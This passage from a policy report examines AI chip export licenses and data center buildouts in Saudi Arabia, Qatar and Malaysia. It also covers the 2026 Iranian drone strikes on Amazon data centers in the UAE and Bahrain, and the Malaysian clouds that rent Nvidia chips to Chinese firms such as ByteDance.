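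Saudi money has also gone into American AI, with Humain investing $3 billion in Elon Musk's xAI in February 2026, according to *Саудовцы вложат миллиарды в стартап Маска* on the Azerbaijani news site Haqqin.az. That is more than Aramco's total cash contribution to Humain. xAI is supposed to become one of Humain's biggest partners in Saudi Arabia.

### What is running

Humain received its first Nvidia chips in late 2025, as Amwal's *هُومَان تتسلم أول شحنة من أحدث رقاقات الذكاء الاصطناعي من NVIDIA* reported. By early September 2026 it had at least two systems in use. One, its cloud service, runs on Nvidia's B300 chips and already has Saudi government agencies and companies as customers, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle*. The other combines AMD's MI355X chips with Cisco networking equipment, and The National's *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco*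 (2026) reports that it will serve customers inside and outside the kingdom. Neither article gives the size of the system it describes.

Based on its export license, Humain owns at most roughly the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s, less than 0.5% of world AI compute, unless BIS has approved more since then.

Saudi Arabia had 467 megawatts of data centers in the first quarter of 2026, across all operators and uses, according to the Saudi communications ministry's statement *Saudi Arabia Reshapes the Future of the Digital Economy* (MCIT, 2026). In August 2025, Amin said that Humain's sites in Riyadh and Dammam would open in the second quarter of 2026 with up to 100 megawatts each, according to Reuters' *Saudi's Humain to launch data centers with US chips in early 2026* (2025). Reports on the two systems running by early September 2026 don't show how much of that capacity Humain finished.

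### What is on order and what is promised

The firmest recent order dates from October 2026, when Humain and Nvidia agreed on up to 84 megawatts, or about 27,000 chips, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Deployment of the first 14 megawatts, about 6,000 B300 chips for Humain's cloud, was to start before the end of the year. The other 70 megawatts still depend on final agreements and would use Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, from mid-2027. An unnamed American client would get 50 of those 70 megawatts, which is about 60% of the whole order if it all goes through.

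The October order is much smaller than what Humain and its partners announced in 2025. The table's older figures come from Amwal and from Al Majalla's *The full list of Saudi–US deals clinched in Washington*. The newer ones come from The National and from MCIT's *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026).

| Partner | Announced in November 2025 | Position in autumn 2026 |
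|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Up to 600,000 units in three years, some of them possibly in the United States | About 27,000 chips, most of them not yet final |
| Amazon | Up to 150,000 Nvidia chips in Riyadh | Up to 50 megawatts by 2028, partly with Amazon's own chips |
| AMD and Cisco | 100 megawatts at first, later 1 gigawatt | First system running, 1 gigawatt still planned by 2030 |

The Amazon figures use different units, but we can compare them using the October order, which implies about 2.3 kilowatts per B300 chip. At that rate, 150,000 B300s would need around 350 megawatts, about seven times what Amazon and Humain now promise for 2028.

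Two other projects from November 2025 are larger than any site now under construction: a 500-megawatt data center for xAI and a 2-gigawatt cluster with Luma AI, an American developer of video models. EnterpriseAM's *Humain’s buildout picks up an Egyptian-Indian crew* (2026) still listed the xAI site among Humain's commitments in October 2026.

Work has started on some smaller sites. A 250-megawatt contract with the Saudi firm Al Moammar Information Systems reached the work-order stage in October. In Riyadh, Humain and the telecom subsidiary Center3 have hired contractors for a first phase of 16.2 megawatts, due in early 2028. At Oxagon, an industrial zone in the new city of Neom, construction has begun on 100 megawatts of a campus that may reach 1.5 gigawatts.

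Humain is targeting 1.7 gigawatts in 2027, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). Even if none of them overlap, the three projects above and the two sites from 2025 add up to about 570 megawatts, a third of that target. If the target means operating capacity, Humain is very unlikely to meet it.

The Oxagon site shows how many parties can be involved. DataVolt, a Saudi developer, will own and operate the buildings. Nebius, an AI cloud company based in the Netherlands, has signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 megawatts from late 2027. It would install Nvidia hardware there and serve its own customers around the world, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom*. Those customers would be the final users, and neither Humain nor the Saudi government would necessarily know who they are.

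### The memorandum and the license

The United States and Saudi Arabia signed an AI memorandum of understanding in November 2025, during the crown prince's visit to Washington. It gives the kingdom access to American AI systems "while protecting U.S. technology from foreign influence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). The fact sheet does not specify the number of chips or the safeguards. On the same visit, the crown prince raised the Saudi pledge to invest in the United States from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion.

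Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the Saudi foreign minister also signed a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia and US sign ‘Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership’*. This is probably the same agreement under its diplomatic name.

The US Commerce Department approved the chips for Humain and G42 in a separate decision, which it announced on November 19. In its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the department made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and promised that BIS would monitor compliance. It didn't list the requirements but wrote that BIS "is engaging with the companies" about them, which suggests that some details were still open at the time.

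One Saudi commitment is public because Amin described it. Three weeks before the approval, he said Humain had given American officials detailed guarantees, including a promise not to buy Huawei equipment. "In our case, I will never do that," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025).

The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) treats the approvals as a precedent for what it calls "Compute Diplomacy", the use of chip exports to build alliances. The precedent led to the July 2026 rule for the UAE, but Saudi Arabia has only the license so far.

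### What Abu Dhabi has that Riyadh lacks

BIS can revoke a Saudi license for a specific product or user. June Park told EnterpriseAM that the kingdom's access "may be ephemeral". The UAE's position isn't permanent either, because BIS can change its rule quickly and G42's approval has an end date. If an American administration wanted to stop shipments to the Gulf, the UAE's status would delay it only slightly.

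G42 has no quantity limit, while Humain has a fixed allowance and has to apply again when it runs out, which gives BIS another chance to delay, refuse or add conditions. This difference matters more when relations are good.

Humain could soon exceed its known allowance of chips equivalent to 35,000 GB300s. The October order includes 6,000 B300s, which are in the same class as the GB300 and would use up roughly 6,000 of the allowance. That leaves about 29,000 for the order's 21,000 Vera Rubin chips. If the Commerce Department counts each Vera Rubin chip as more than about 1.4 GB300s, the order alone would exceed the allowance, without counting the Nvidia chips Humain already runs. The department hasn't explained how it converts newer chips into GB300s, and it may have since approved more for Humain or its American client. But Humain's plan for 600,000 Nvidia units is 17 times the known allowance,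 so most of the plan depends on licenses the department hasn't announced.

Humain's partners face similar uncertainty. Amazon can ship chips to its own data centers in the UAE without a license, but the exemption doesn't extend to Saudi Arabia. Nebius would also need permission for the hardware at Oxagon. This makes Humain's financing method harder to use, because lenders have to consider whether the chips will arrive.

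Humain's license may give the US government stronger legal means of finding out who uses the company's chips than it has for the chips G42 has imported since July 2026. Humain must meet security and reporting requirements as a condition of its approval, while G42's planned system for tracking its chips is voluntary. How much the license helps depends on the details of those requirements, which the Commerce Department hasn't described publicly.

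### Why Saudi Arabia has less

Defense status, the most common explanation, can't explain much by itself. The UAE has been a Major Defense Partner since 2024, while Saudi Arabia is a Major Non-NATO Ally, a more common status. But the UAE already had its status when the Biden administration capped the country's chip imports in January 2025, and ten months later Saudi Arabia's Humain and the UAE's G42 got the same allowance despite the difference. Saudi Arabia has also moved closer to Washington, with a Strategic Defense Agreement in November 2025 and American approval to buy F-35 fighter jets.

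The war with Iran is a more likely explanation because it came after Saudi Arabia and the UAE received equal licenses in 2025 and before their treatment diverged in 2026. When BIS upgraded the UAE's status, it cited the country's role in the American campaign. That explains the upgrade, but not whether BIS considered one for Saudi Arabia and decided against it.

Park also said it isn't clear whether Humain has anything comparable to the BIS export control officer in the UAE, where compliance "may seem more legible to Washington". This is evidence that American officials can see more in the UAE, but not that Emirati companies follow the rules better. The officer is there to stop smuggling networks, so his presence also shows that the UAE has had a smuggling problem. BIS promised to monitor Humain too.

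Timing might account for part of the gap. The UAE agreed on its framework in May 2025, six months before the Saudi memorandum, and BIS published the UAE rule 14 months after that agreement. At the same pace, a Saudi rule would appear around January 2027. A rule around then would support the timing explanation, which will look much weaker if 2027 passes without one. Park herself said to take this idea "with a grain of salt", and BIS didn't mention Saudi Arabia in the July rule.

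### Chinese cloud companies in the kingdom

Ties to China are the other obvious possible explanation, and Saudi Arabia has many. Huawei opened a cloud data center in Riyadh in September 2023 and has its regional headquarters there. Earlier that year it announced plans to invest $400 million in its Saudi cloud business over five years (TechNode, 2023). According to a company release on Mid-East.Info, the Saudi regulator has given Huawei Cloud its highest class of license for cloud providers, which lets it serve customers with strict data protection requirements.

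Other Chinese companies have followed. Alibaba Cloud operates in the kingdom, according to the communications ministry, and EqualOcean reported that Tencent announced in February 2025 that it would build its first Middle Eastern data center there. In September 2026, the Saudi phone company Mobily and BytePlus, a subsidiary of TikTok's owner ByteDance, announced that they would jointly invest more than $150 million in cloud services, according to MCIT's *LEAP 2026 Day Two* (2026). G42 had sold its stake in ByteDance two years earlier.

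Amin's promise about Huawei applies only to Humain. The Saudi government didn't promise to keep Chinese cloud companies out, and the BytePlus deal came ten months after Humain got its license. Washington evidently accepted Humain's avoidance of Huawei as enough, even though Saudi Arabia as a whole does not avoid the company.

These companies' presence doesn't mean that they have American AI chips. The 2023 export rule applies to companies headquartered in China wherever they take delivery, so Huawei or BytePlus would need a license to install advanced Nvidia chips in Riyadh. They could more easily rent chips from a Saudi owner, in which case Humain's customer checks matter more than its choice of equipment. A company that keeps its promise never to buy from Huawei can still rent Nvidia chips to a Chinese customer if its license allows it.

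Ties to China only weakly explain the gap between Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Members of Congress have raised concerns about both countries, and Emirati state funds still invest in China. Park found no formal public statement that Washington prefers one country to the other because of its ties to China. The clearest difference is that the Emirati company G42 gave up existing Chinese ties, while Saudi Arabia's Humain, a new company, only had to promise not to form them.

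### Qatar

Qatar has approached American AI mainly as an investor. Its sovereign wealth fund, the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), has invested in Anthropic, but the size of its stake isn't public. When Anthropic filed to sell shares in October 2026, no Gulf investor held the 5% that would have required disclosure, according to EnterpriseAM. Existing investors expect a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $1.75 trillion, which would make a stake just under 5% worth roughly $75 billion to $87 billion. QIA could therefore hold a very large stake without being named in the filing, but even that would not give Qatar the right to buy chips.

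In November 2026, the Commerce Department announced 300,000 chips for Qatar. Up to 200,000 are for data centers owned by American companies, which leaves at least 100,000 for others. If the chips are about as powerful as the GB300, the total is more than eight times Humain's allowance from a year earlier, and 100,000 alone is nearly three times that allowance. Both Qatar and Saudi Arabia are Major Non-NATO Allies, so defense status can't explain the difference. American ownership might, since it would keep most of the chips under companies that Washington can regulate directly. But the 300,000 figure is a ceiling on future purchases, and Qatar still needs the data centers and power to run the chips.

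## The 2026 strikes on Gulf data centers

In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged two data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, all belonging to Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). A drone strike can cut off all of a data center's users at once, including those permitted to use its chips under export licenses.

### How the sites failed

Amazon groups its data centers into regions and splits each region into at least three availability zones. Each zone is one or more data centers with its own power, far enough from the others that a fire or flood shouldn't reach two zones. All the zones in a region are still within 100 kilometers of each other, according to WTOP News' *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), an Associated Press story. This design works well against accidents, which rarely hit two zones at once,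 but an attacker can deliberately target two.

According to AWS's status log for customers, "objects" struck a data center in one of its three UAE zones, mec1-az2, on the afternoon of March 1, local time, and started a fire. The fire department cut power to the building and its generators. The next morning, a second UAE zone and one zone in Bahrain lost power. Amazon then confirmed that drones had hit two of its UAE facilities directly and that another had come down close to its Bahrain site. The strikes caused structural damage, and water from the firefighting damaged some equipment.

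Amazon's main storage service can survive the total loss of one zone, but not two. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* describes the loss of two zones as simultaneous and says it broke customers' standard recovery plans. But in Amazon's log, the two UAE failures are about 17 hours apart, so customers had some time after the first to copy their data elsewhere. Fortune (2026) reported that the outages affected banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region.

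On March 2, Amazon expected recovery to take "at least a day". On April 30 it expected several months, and on September 15 it gave up on recovering part of the data.

Amazon can't restore data that customers stored only in mec1-az2, a zone in the UAE. In Bahrain, the damage covered more than one zone, so Amazon can't restore data stored only in that region. Most customers had already moved. Amazon says it remains committed to both countries. It is replacing equipment in the UAE and has promised more news on Bahrain in early 2027. In mid-November, its status page still listed both disruptions as unresolved.

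Amazon hasn't said how many servers or AI chips it lost.

### Later attacks and Iran's stated reasons

Amazon's Bahrain operations were disrupted a second time in late March, according to w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026), which cites Reuters. Iran struck an Amazon facility in Bahrain again on April 1, and the country's interior ministry confirmed a fire, according to News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain, causes temporary disruption* (2026). Amazon said in its September notice that a second zone failed in April and that the whole region then became unavailable.

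The evidence for other attacks is weaker. Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) said on April 2 that it had struck an Oracle data center in Dubai, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026). In July, after President Trump suspended a ceasefire, the IRGC said cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain. AzerNEWS's *Iran says it struck Amazon data center infrastructure in Bahrain* notes that nobody had independently verified this. Bahrain said it had intercepted Iranian attacks but didn't name the targets, according to The Jerusalem Post. Even a direct hit would have made little difference to Amazon's customers, because Amazon's Bahrain region had been offline since April.

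Iran's Fars news agency gave the first explanation, saying that Iran had attacked the Bahrain site on purpose to identify the role of such centers in supporting "the enemy's military" and intelligence work. Fortune reported that the US military runs some of its workloads on AWS, including Anthropic's AI model Claude for some intelligence functions. That doesn't show that the Bahrain site handled any of those workloads.

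*Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defense think tank RUSI, calls it "highly likely" that Iran meant to hit the UAE data centers. Iran's other strikes in the Gulf had been fairly precise, and a data center is a large target. After the attacks, another Iranian news agency published the IRGC's list of "legitimate targets", which included the offices and infrastructure of Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Nvidia. Oracle and Nvidia are partners in Stargate UAE.

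Iran's later explanations were partly about revenge. In April, the IRGC cited the killing of Iranians, and in July it cited American airstrikes on a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin. If Iran attacks data centers partly because they are valuable and American, a site with no military customers isn't safe either. The conditions Washington prefers for the Gulf, such as American owners and tenants, might even make a site a more attractive target.

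### Why some work can move and some can't

Within a day, Amazon told customers to restore their backups in other regions, "ideally in Europe". Most of them could move because software such as online shops and payroll databases runs on ordinary servers, which Amazon has in 39 regions. But spare capacity was limited even for this kind of work. Hours after the first strike, Amazon warned that demand in the surviving UAE zones might force customers to wait or to choose a different type of server.

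A government that runs its own data center has more trouble moving its work elsewhere than a hyperscaler does. Jesse Marks, head of the consultancy Rihla Research & Advisory, told EnterpriseAM that a hyperscaler can shift work abroad because it already has sites around the world. If a state loses a facility that isn't connected to a hyperscaler, he asked, "where do you move your workload?" The state may have no second site with enough capacity, and its own laws may bar it from sending tax or police records abroad.

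If its Gulf data centers were hit, G42 could move some of its computing to Core42's sites in New York and Minneapolis. But those sites are much smaller than Stargate UAE, and customers who chose G42 to keep their data out of American hands might not want to use them.

Training a large AI model is harder to move than either. A training run spreads one calculation over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so the chips generally have to be close together on a very fast network. Developers regularly save the partly trained model, and a copy kept abroad would survive a strike. But they can't resume at the same speed without another cluster of similar size, and owners rarely leave such clusters idle when chips are scarce.

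If the first part of Stargate UAE held 300,000 H100-equivalents, the upper end of the earlier estimate, losing it would remove almost 2% of the world's AI compute. To replace it, the tenant would have to take capacity from another user or wait for new chips.

Running a finished model for users is easier to move elsewhere than training, because copies of the model can run on smaller groups of chips in many places. Amazon's list of disrupted services in the UAE includes Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models, but its notices don't mention a training cluster. The strikes are therefore much better evidence of how ordinary cloud service copes with an attack than of what losing a site like Stargate UAE would do.

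### Building after the strikes

Construction of Stargate UAE continued during the war, and Amazon kept its plans for Saudi Arabia. In March, Halverson wrote in *Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centers highlight tech's exposure* that it was unclear whether the attacks would affect Amazon's expansion in the region, including a $5.3 billion Saudi data center hub due to launch in 2026. The Saudi government has since announced that Amazon's cloud region there will open in December.

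The Middle East has about 1 gigawatt of data center capacity in operation, 2.2 gigawatts under construction and another 12 gigawatts in planning, according to JLL figures that EnterpriseAM reports. These totals cover all kinds of data centers, so only part of the capacity is for AI chips. About four-fifths of the total is still in planning, so planners can still change where and how they build it.

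Besides spreading the Abu Dhabi project over several sites, officials have looked at underground and blast-resistant construction, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, a Reuters story. None of these measures would remove the danger. Smaller sites limit what one drone can destroy, but they are all within range of the same missiles, and splitting up a cluster makes it less useful for training. Burying the servers protects them better than it protects the power lines and cooling equipment, which need a connection to the surface. At Amazon's first site, firefighters had to cut the power.

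Security consultants estimate that fences, gatehouses and vehicle barriers cost $5 million to $20 million per site. These keep out intruders and vehicles but don't stop drones. The consultants also say that advanced security can take up to 5% of construction costs. That would be $1.5 billion if Stargate UAE's entire expected cost of $30 billion were for construction, but the real figure should be lower because much of the money probably pays for chips.

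Insurance may add to owners' costs. Commercial property policies usually exclude war damage, so owners have to buy separate cover or bear the loss.

Governments mostly provide air defense, and the Gulf states have a good deal of it. The UAE intercepted hundreds of Iranian missiles during the war. But drones still hit two Amazon facilities there at the start, and the same defenses also have to protect military bases, refineries and water supplies. Strikes on power plants can also cut electricity to data centers that aren't hit themselves. During the July attacks, Kuwait's electricity ministry said that Iranian strikes had set fire to several power and desalination plants, according to The Jerusalem Post.

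### Copies of the state abroad

Gulf governments are also discussing "digital embassies", servers that a country owns and keeps abroad under its own laws, with the host's consent. Estonia keeps copies of its core government databases in a data center in Luxembourg, which Luxembourg's officials can't enter without Estonian approval. No Gulf state has such an arrangement yet, though Marks told EnterpriseAM that the Emiratis have been "at the forefront of the conversation" and that some talks have probably taken place.

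The obstacle is trust, because the host has to accept data on its territory that it can't inspect, and the data's owner has to worry that whoever controls the building could look at it anyway. Yasir Atalan of CSIS, a Washington think tank, said that non-sensitive data already moves abroad through the cloud, "but not the government data". He expects progress to depend on whether countries offer each other the same terms. Marks thinks a simpler arrangement for emergencies will probably come first.

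A digital embassy would help a government keep its records and basic services. It would do little for AI computing power, because the version under discussion is a very small data center inside an embassy. A state that wanted a backup for a large AI cluster would need a second cluster abroad, which would cost roughly as much as the first.

### What a site within missile range is worth

The strikes suggest that American strategists should value a chip in the Gulf less than the same chip in Texas. How much less depends on when Washington would need it, because an adversary has the most reason to attack during a crisis. A Gulf site might be available 95% of the time over ten years, to take an invented figure, but far less in the months when it matters most. Amazon's regions have been wholly or partly out of service for more than eight months. If a contest over AI were decided in a period of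 that length, an equally damaged AI cluster would contribute almost nothing.

An attack on a data center poses a different risk from diversion to China. A destroyed chip reduces the computing power the United States had counted on without adding to China's. China also wouldn't have to carry out the attack, since a war between Washington and Tehran was enough to take the sites offline.

Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute sees no reason for the war to stop the buildout. He told EnterpriseAM that the Gulf "is not the first region to build and expand compute infrastructure under fire", and pointed to Ukraine. The continued construction supports him, and shows that investors and governments still expect the sites to pay off over their lifetimes. Even if they are right, they could lose a site for half a year when it is needed most. The interceptions are stronger evidence in the Gulf's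 favor, because they show that its governments will spend scarce weapons on defense. But they don't show that air defense can protect every large building, and a campus of ten square miles is impossible to hide.

Despite the danger of attack, Washington gave the UAE better access to chips four months after the strikes, partly as a reward for its role in the war. June Park told EnterpriseAM that whether a site's exposure to attack should affect its access to chips is "a valid point of argument and debate" among cloud companies. Neither the published rule for the UAE nor the Commerce Department's statement on the Saudi licenses requires air defense or backup capacity elsewhere.

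The case for building in the Gulf despite the risk of attack depends on what would otherwise happen to the chips. If an American data center has power ready for them, sending them to Abu Dhabi adds risk and gains no computing power. If they would otherwise sit in a warehouse for a year waiting for a grid connection, a Gulf site that runs for that year is worth having even if a war later shuts it down. This argument is strongest for ordinary cloud service and running finished models, which operators can move elsewhere when a warning comes, and weakest for a long training run that the United States couldn't risk losing.

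## Malaysia and its neighbors: American cloud companies and Chinese tenants side by side

Until November 2026, a Malaysian cloud company could buy advanced Nvidia chips without the kind of license that G42 and Humain needed, and could then rent them to a Chinese customer. American cloud companies were expanding in Malaysia at the same time. ByteDance and Oracle both rent space from DayOne, a Singapore company whose largest sites are in the southern Malaysian state of Johor.

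### Why Johor grew

Johor's data center boom began with a shortage in Singapore, which stopped approving new data centers for three years, until January 2022, because power and water were scarce. In 2024 Singapore offered just 300 megawatts of new capacity "in the near term", according to Asia Financial's *China May be Hit by Malaysia’s Move to Slow Data Centre Growth*. Johor is across the border and has cheaper land and electricity. Thailand might have competed for the demand Singapore couldn't meet, but its long political upheaval deterred some companies.

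By the end of 2024, Johor had 12 operating data centers with a combined capacity of about 370 megawatts. Rangu Salgame, who runs the Singapore-based operator Princeton Digital Group, told Fortune (2025) that he had never seen capacity grow so fast anywhere. His own company had just opened the first part of a $1.5 billion campus in Johor.

Some of the demand came from China. In 2021 the Chinese government called on the country's data center operators to expand abroad, especially to countries in its Belt and Road investment program, such as Malaysia. GDS, one of the largest operators, opened a campus in Johor about two years later. It then gradually reduced its stake in its overseas business, which became the independent company DayOne in January 2025. Lee Ting Han, a Johor state official, called such changes "rebranding" and said Chinese firms wanted a wider range of clients because they saw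 trade tension coming. DayOne's chief executive said the company had always intended to separate from its parent.

Other Chinese operators remained Chinese companies. Bloomberg's *Chinese Data Center Firm Zdata Seeks $500 Million Private Loan* (2025) reported that Zdata, whose clients include Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, was seeking the loan to build in Johor. The 2023 American rules stopped Chinese companies from buying advanced chips for a site like this, but not from constructing the building.

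American companies came for many of the same reasons. Google plans to spend $15 billion in Malaysia over the next two years, and Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle are expanding there too. Analysts at Kenanga, a Malaysian investment bank, expect more such expansion as hyperscalers run into limits on building at home. Malaysia approved about $300 million of data center investment in 2021 and about $23 billion in the first half of 2026, which was 44% of all the investment it approved in those six months.

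### Four figures for one buildout

Malaysia had approved 117 data centers by November 2026, and 55 of them were operating. Measured in power, though, the buildout was only about 6% complete.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 0.71 GW | Electricity that data centers actually used in 2025 |
| About 1.4 GW | Existing capacity, as people in the industry estimate it |
| 12.3 GW | Planned capacity with a secured electricity supply |
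| 23.5 GW | Maximum demand if developers finish all 117 approved sites |

The lowest figure comes from a government report that CNA's *Peninsular Malaysia power use seen up 4.9% in 2027* summarizes. The industry estimate is from The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*, and Kenanga's 12.3 gigawatts is from The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026). Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani gave the highest figure, which applies "upon completion", according to The Straits Times' *Strict environmental conditions imposed on data centres, says Malaysian PM Anwar*.

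The estimate of 1.4 gigawatts is fairly consistent with electricity data. Data centers used an average of 7% of the country's power in 2026, according to the Energy Commission's chief executive in The Straits Times' *Malaysian data centres guzzle more power as temperatures soar* (2026). The government expects Peninsular Malaysia to use 142 terawatt-hours this year, and 7% of that is an average draw of about 1.1 gigawatts, which is plausible for 1.4 gigawatts of heavily used capacity.

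The 23.5 gigawatts can't be a realistic forecast for the next few years, because the whole country is expected to need only 22.5 gigawatts in 2027. Official projections are also hard to reconcile. In October 2026, the government cited an energy ministry projection that data centers would need 12.9 gigawatts by 2030 and 20.9 by 2040. In November, the same ministry said data centers would account for 21% of a national demand of 49.8 gigawatts in 2050, according to The Straits Times' *Data centres to double Malaysian electricity demand by 2050*. That is about 10.5 gigawatts, less than the October projection for 2030. The October projection may reflect how much power developers have requested, while the November one may reflect how much the ministry thinks they will use.

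A former manager of a Malaysian project told The Straits Times that data center operators sign up for large amounts of electricity to lock in the price, since the profit can outweigh any penalty for not using it. Johari wants operators to pay for all the power they book, so a data center that booked 100 megawatts and used 50 would pay for all 100.

The grid will probably determine how much of the pipeline gets built. The research firm BMI expects new data centers in Johor to use about 30 terawatt-hours a year by 2031, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia data center boom to strain electricity supply* (2026). That is an average of 3.4 gigawatts, a lot for one state but far below the announced totals. BMI thinks grid connections could be a worse bottleneck than power plants, because major upgrades take five to ten years. Malaysia now also requires new operators to show that they have their own power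 and water before they connect.

These power figures don't show how many AI chips Malaysia has, because ordinary servers use electricity too. The best public estimate for a single site is Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026), which puts one Johor campus at 473 megawatts and 584,000 H100-equivalents. If that is right, the campus has more than seven times the computing power that G42 could buy under its first large license. But Epoch AI based this estimate on satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment and company statements, and it doesn't know who owns the chips. If some halls contain ordinary servers, the true number of H100-equivalents is lower.

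### How a Chinese company rented American chips

The lawful arrangement involved three separate parties. A data center company provided space, power and cooling. A cloud company from Malaysia, Singapore or elsewhere outside China bought the servers and installed them there. The Chinese customer paid for computing time, and its engineers sent their work over a network. The arrangement relied on the gap that the 2023 rule appeared to leave for renting.

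Aolani Cloud is the best-documented case. Investors including the Singapore venture capital firm K3 Ventures set it up in late 2023 with a holding company in the Cayman Islands. It has leased servers with Nvidia H100 chips in Malaysia to ByteDance since February 2025, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. Aolani told the Wall Street Journal that it followed all export rules and that its customers did not own the chips or have any claim to them. Nvidia said the rules allow such clouds outside controlled countries "by design".

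The two companies then planned a much larger deployment. According to The Standard's *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips, WSJ reports*, Aolani would buy about 500 Nvidia racks with 36,000 Blackwell chips from Aivres, a server maker, and ByteDance would use them for work including AI research. At 164 H100-equivalents per rack, the racks would provide about 82,000 H100-equivalents, almost exactly what G42's first large license allowed. G42 had to promise security measures and reporting to get its chips, but ByteDance needed only a company in Malaysia willing to own the chips it would use.

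The cluster would cost more than $2.5 billion, but Aolani said it was operating with about $100 million worth of hardware. It isn't clear who would pay for the rest, as Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* points out. If lenders financed the purchase because ByteDance had promised to rent the cluster, Aolani would legally own chips that it could not have bought without its Chinese customer. None of these reports describes the large cluster as running.

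A rented chip is about as useful for training a model as an owned one, provided the customer can rent enough of them together. The US Commerce Department has worried about such rentals, including their possible military uses, according to Collmann Griffin, a lawyer and former US sanctions adviser quoted by Asia Financial. But a tenant is easier to cut off than an owner, and neither Aolani nor Washington could do much about a chip already smuggled into China.

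### How much of the capacity serves China

People in the industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity serves the Chinese market. Nobody can check this properly, because Malaysia doesn't require data centers to name their end users. The estimate covers all kinds of computing, so the 700 megawatts serving Chinese customers may not all power Nvidia chips.

The earlier estimates of China's computing power abroad give a rough idea of how much of the Chinese half of Malaysian capacity is used for AI. If China has 2.8 million H100-equivalents, rents 24% of them abroad and has three-quarters of those in Southeast Asia, it rents about 500,000 in the region. At the density Epoch AI assumes for Nusajaya, these would need around 410 megawatts. Even if all of them were in Malaysia, nearly 300 of the 700 megawatts would be left for ordinary servers. This calculation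 combines uncertain figures from different sources, but it suggests that much of the Chinese half is used for things other than AI.

The Straits Times' *Sudden chill amid a boom* (2026) cites several industry and government sources who said that ByteDance leased about 90% of Johor's computing capacity. Johor had 79% of Malaysia's operating capacity in 2025, by its chief minister's count, so ByteDance alone would have about 71% of the country's capacity, which is hard to reconcile with the national estimate. Either the sources meant something narrower than all capacity, or one of the two estimates is badly wrong.

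A person familiar with DayOne gave a much lower figure, saying that TikTok accounted for less than 40% of the company's 2.3 gigawatts of customer bookings and used the space for ordinary processors instead of AI chips. Four of DayOne's five largest customers, including Oracle, were from outside Asia. DayOne has an interest in looking less Chinese, and "TikTok" may not cover everything ByteDance rents. Still, an app with so many users needs a lot of ordinary servers. Bloomberg's *Oracle Said to Advance Indonesia Cloud Services Plan* (2025) described ByteDance as DayOne's largest customer, which is consistent with either account.

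Nvidia itself reportedly tells its cloud partners to limit Chinese customers to 49% and to provide some information about who their customers are. The Straits Times describes the limit as a share of the services a partner offers, but The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026), relaying the Financial Times, describes it as a share of new business. The difference matters for a company such as Aolani if ByteDance is its main customer, as Tom's Hardware thinks highly likely. A cap on all services would force Aolani to find other clients or shrink, whereas a cap on new business would not affect its existing leases. In either form, the limit is a commercial policy that Nvidia can change, and it still lets Chinese companies rent nearly half of what they could otherwise get from each partner.

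American cloud companies account for much of the other half. Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said that the hyperscalers in the country are mostly Western and use their data centers mainly for their own needs. Smaller cloud companies that would rent to any paying customer own the compute most likely to switch between the American and Chinese sides.

### Malaysia's own rules

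Malaysia requires no license to import American AI chips. Since July 14, 2025, however, it has required a permit to export them or move them through the country to another destination. The trade ministry (MITI) announced the requirement that same day in *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025).

The directive has a weaker legal basis than the announcement suggests. The ministry relied on a catch-all section of Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act, which requires exporters to give 30 days' notice if they know or have reason to suspect that someone will misuse an unlisted item. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains in *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* (2025) that the section concerns weapons of mass destruction. An exporter sending servers to an ordinary Chinese internet company could argue that it had no such suspicion.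 The ministry said it was considering adding AI chips to the regular list of controlled items, which would remove that argument.

More than a year later, Johari said that some parties had rented space in Malaysian data centers, imported chips and then re-exported them. The Digital Ministry was reviewing whether existing laws could be used against them, which suggests that the July 2025 permit was less clear than it looked.

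The permit also doesn't restrict renting, because a rented chip never leaves the country. In November 2026, Johari said the government was drafting a law, separate from a broader data center bill it is planning, to make data centers disclose their operators, locations, electricity use and the number of GPUs they import. The disclosures would help officials notice missing chips, for example if a company imported 10,000 and its site used too little power to run them. But officials can't tell how many chips a site has from its electricity use alone, and Johari didn't say whether operators would have to give serial numbers or allow inspections. As he described it, the law also wouldn't make data centers disclose who rents the chips, which is the most useful fact.

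### The export-control clause in the trade agreement

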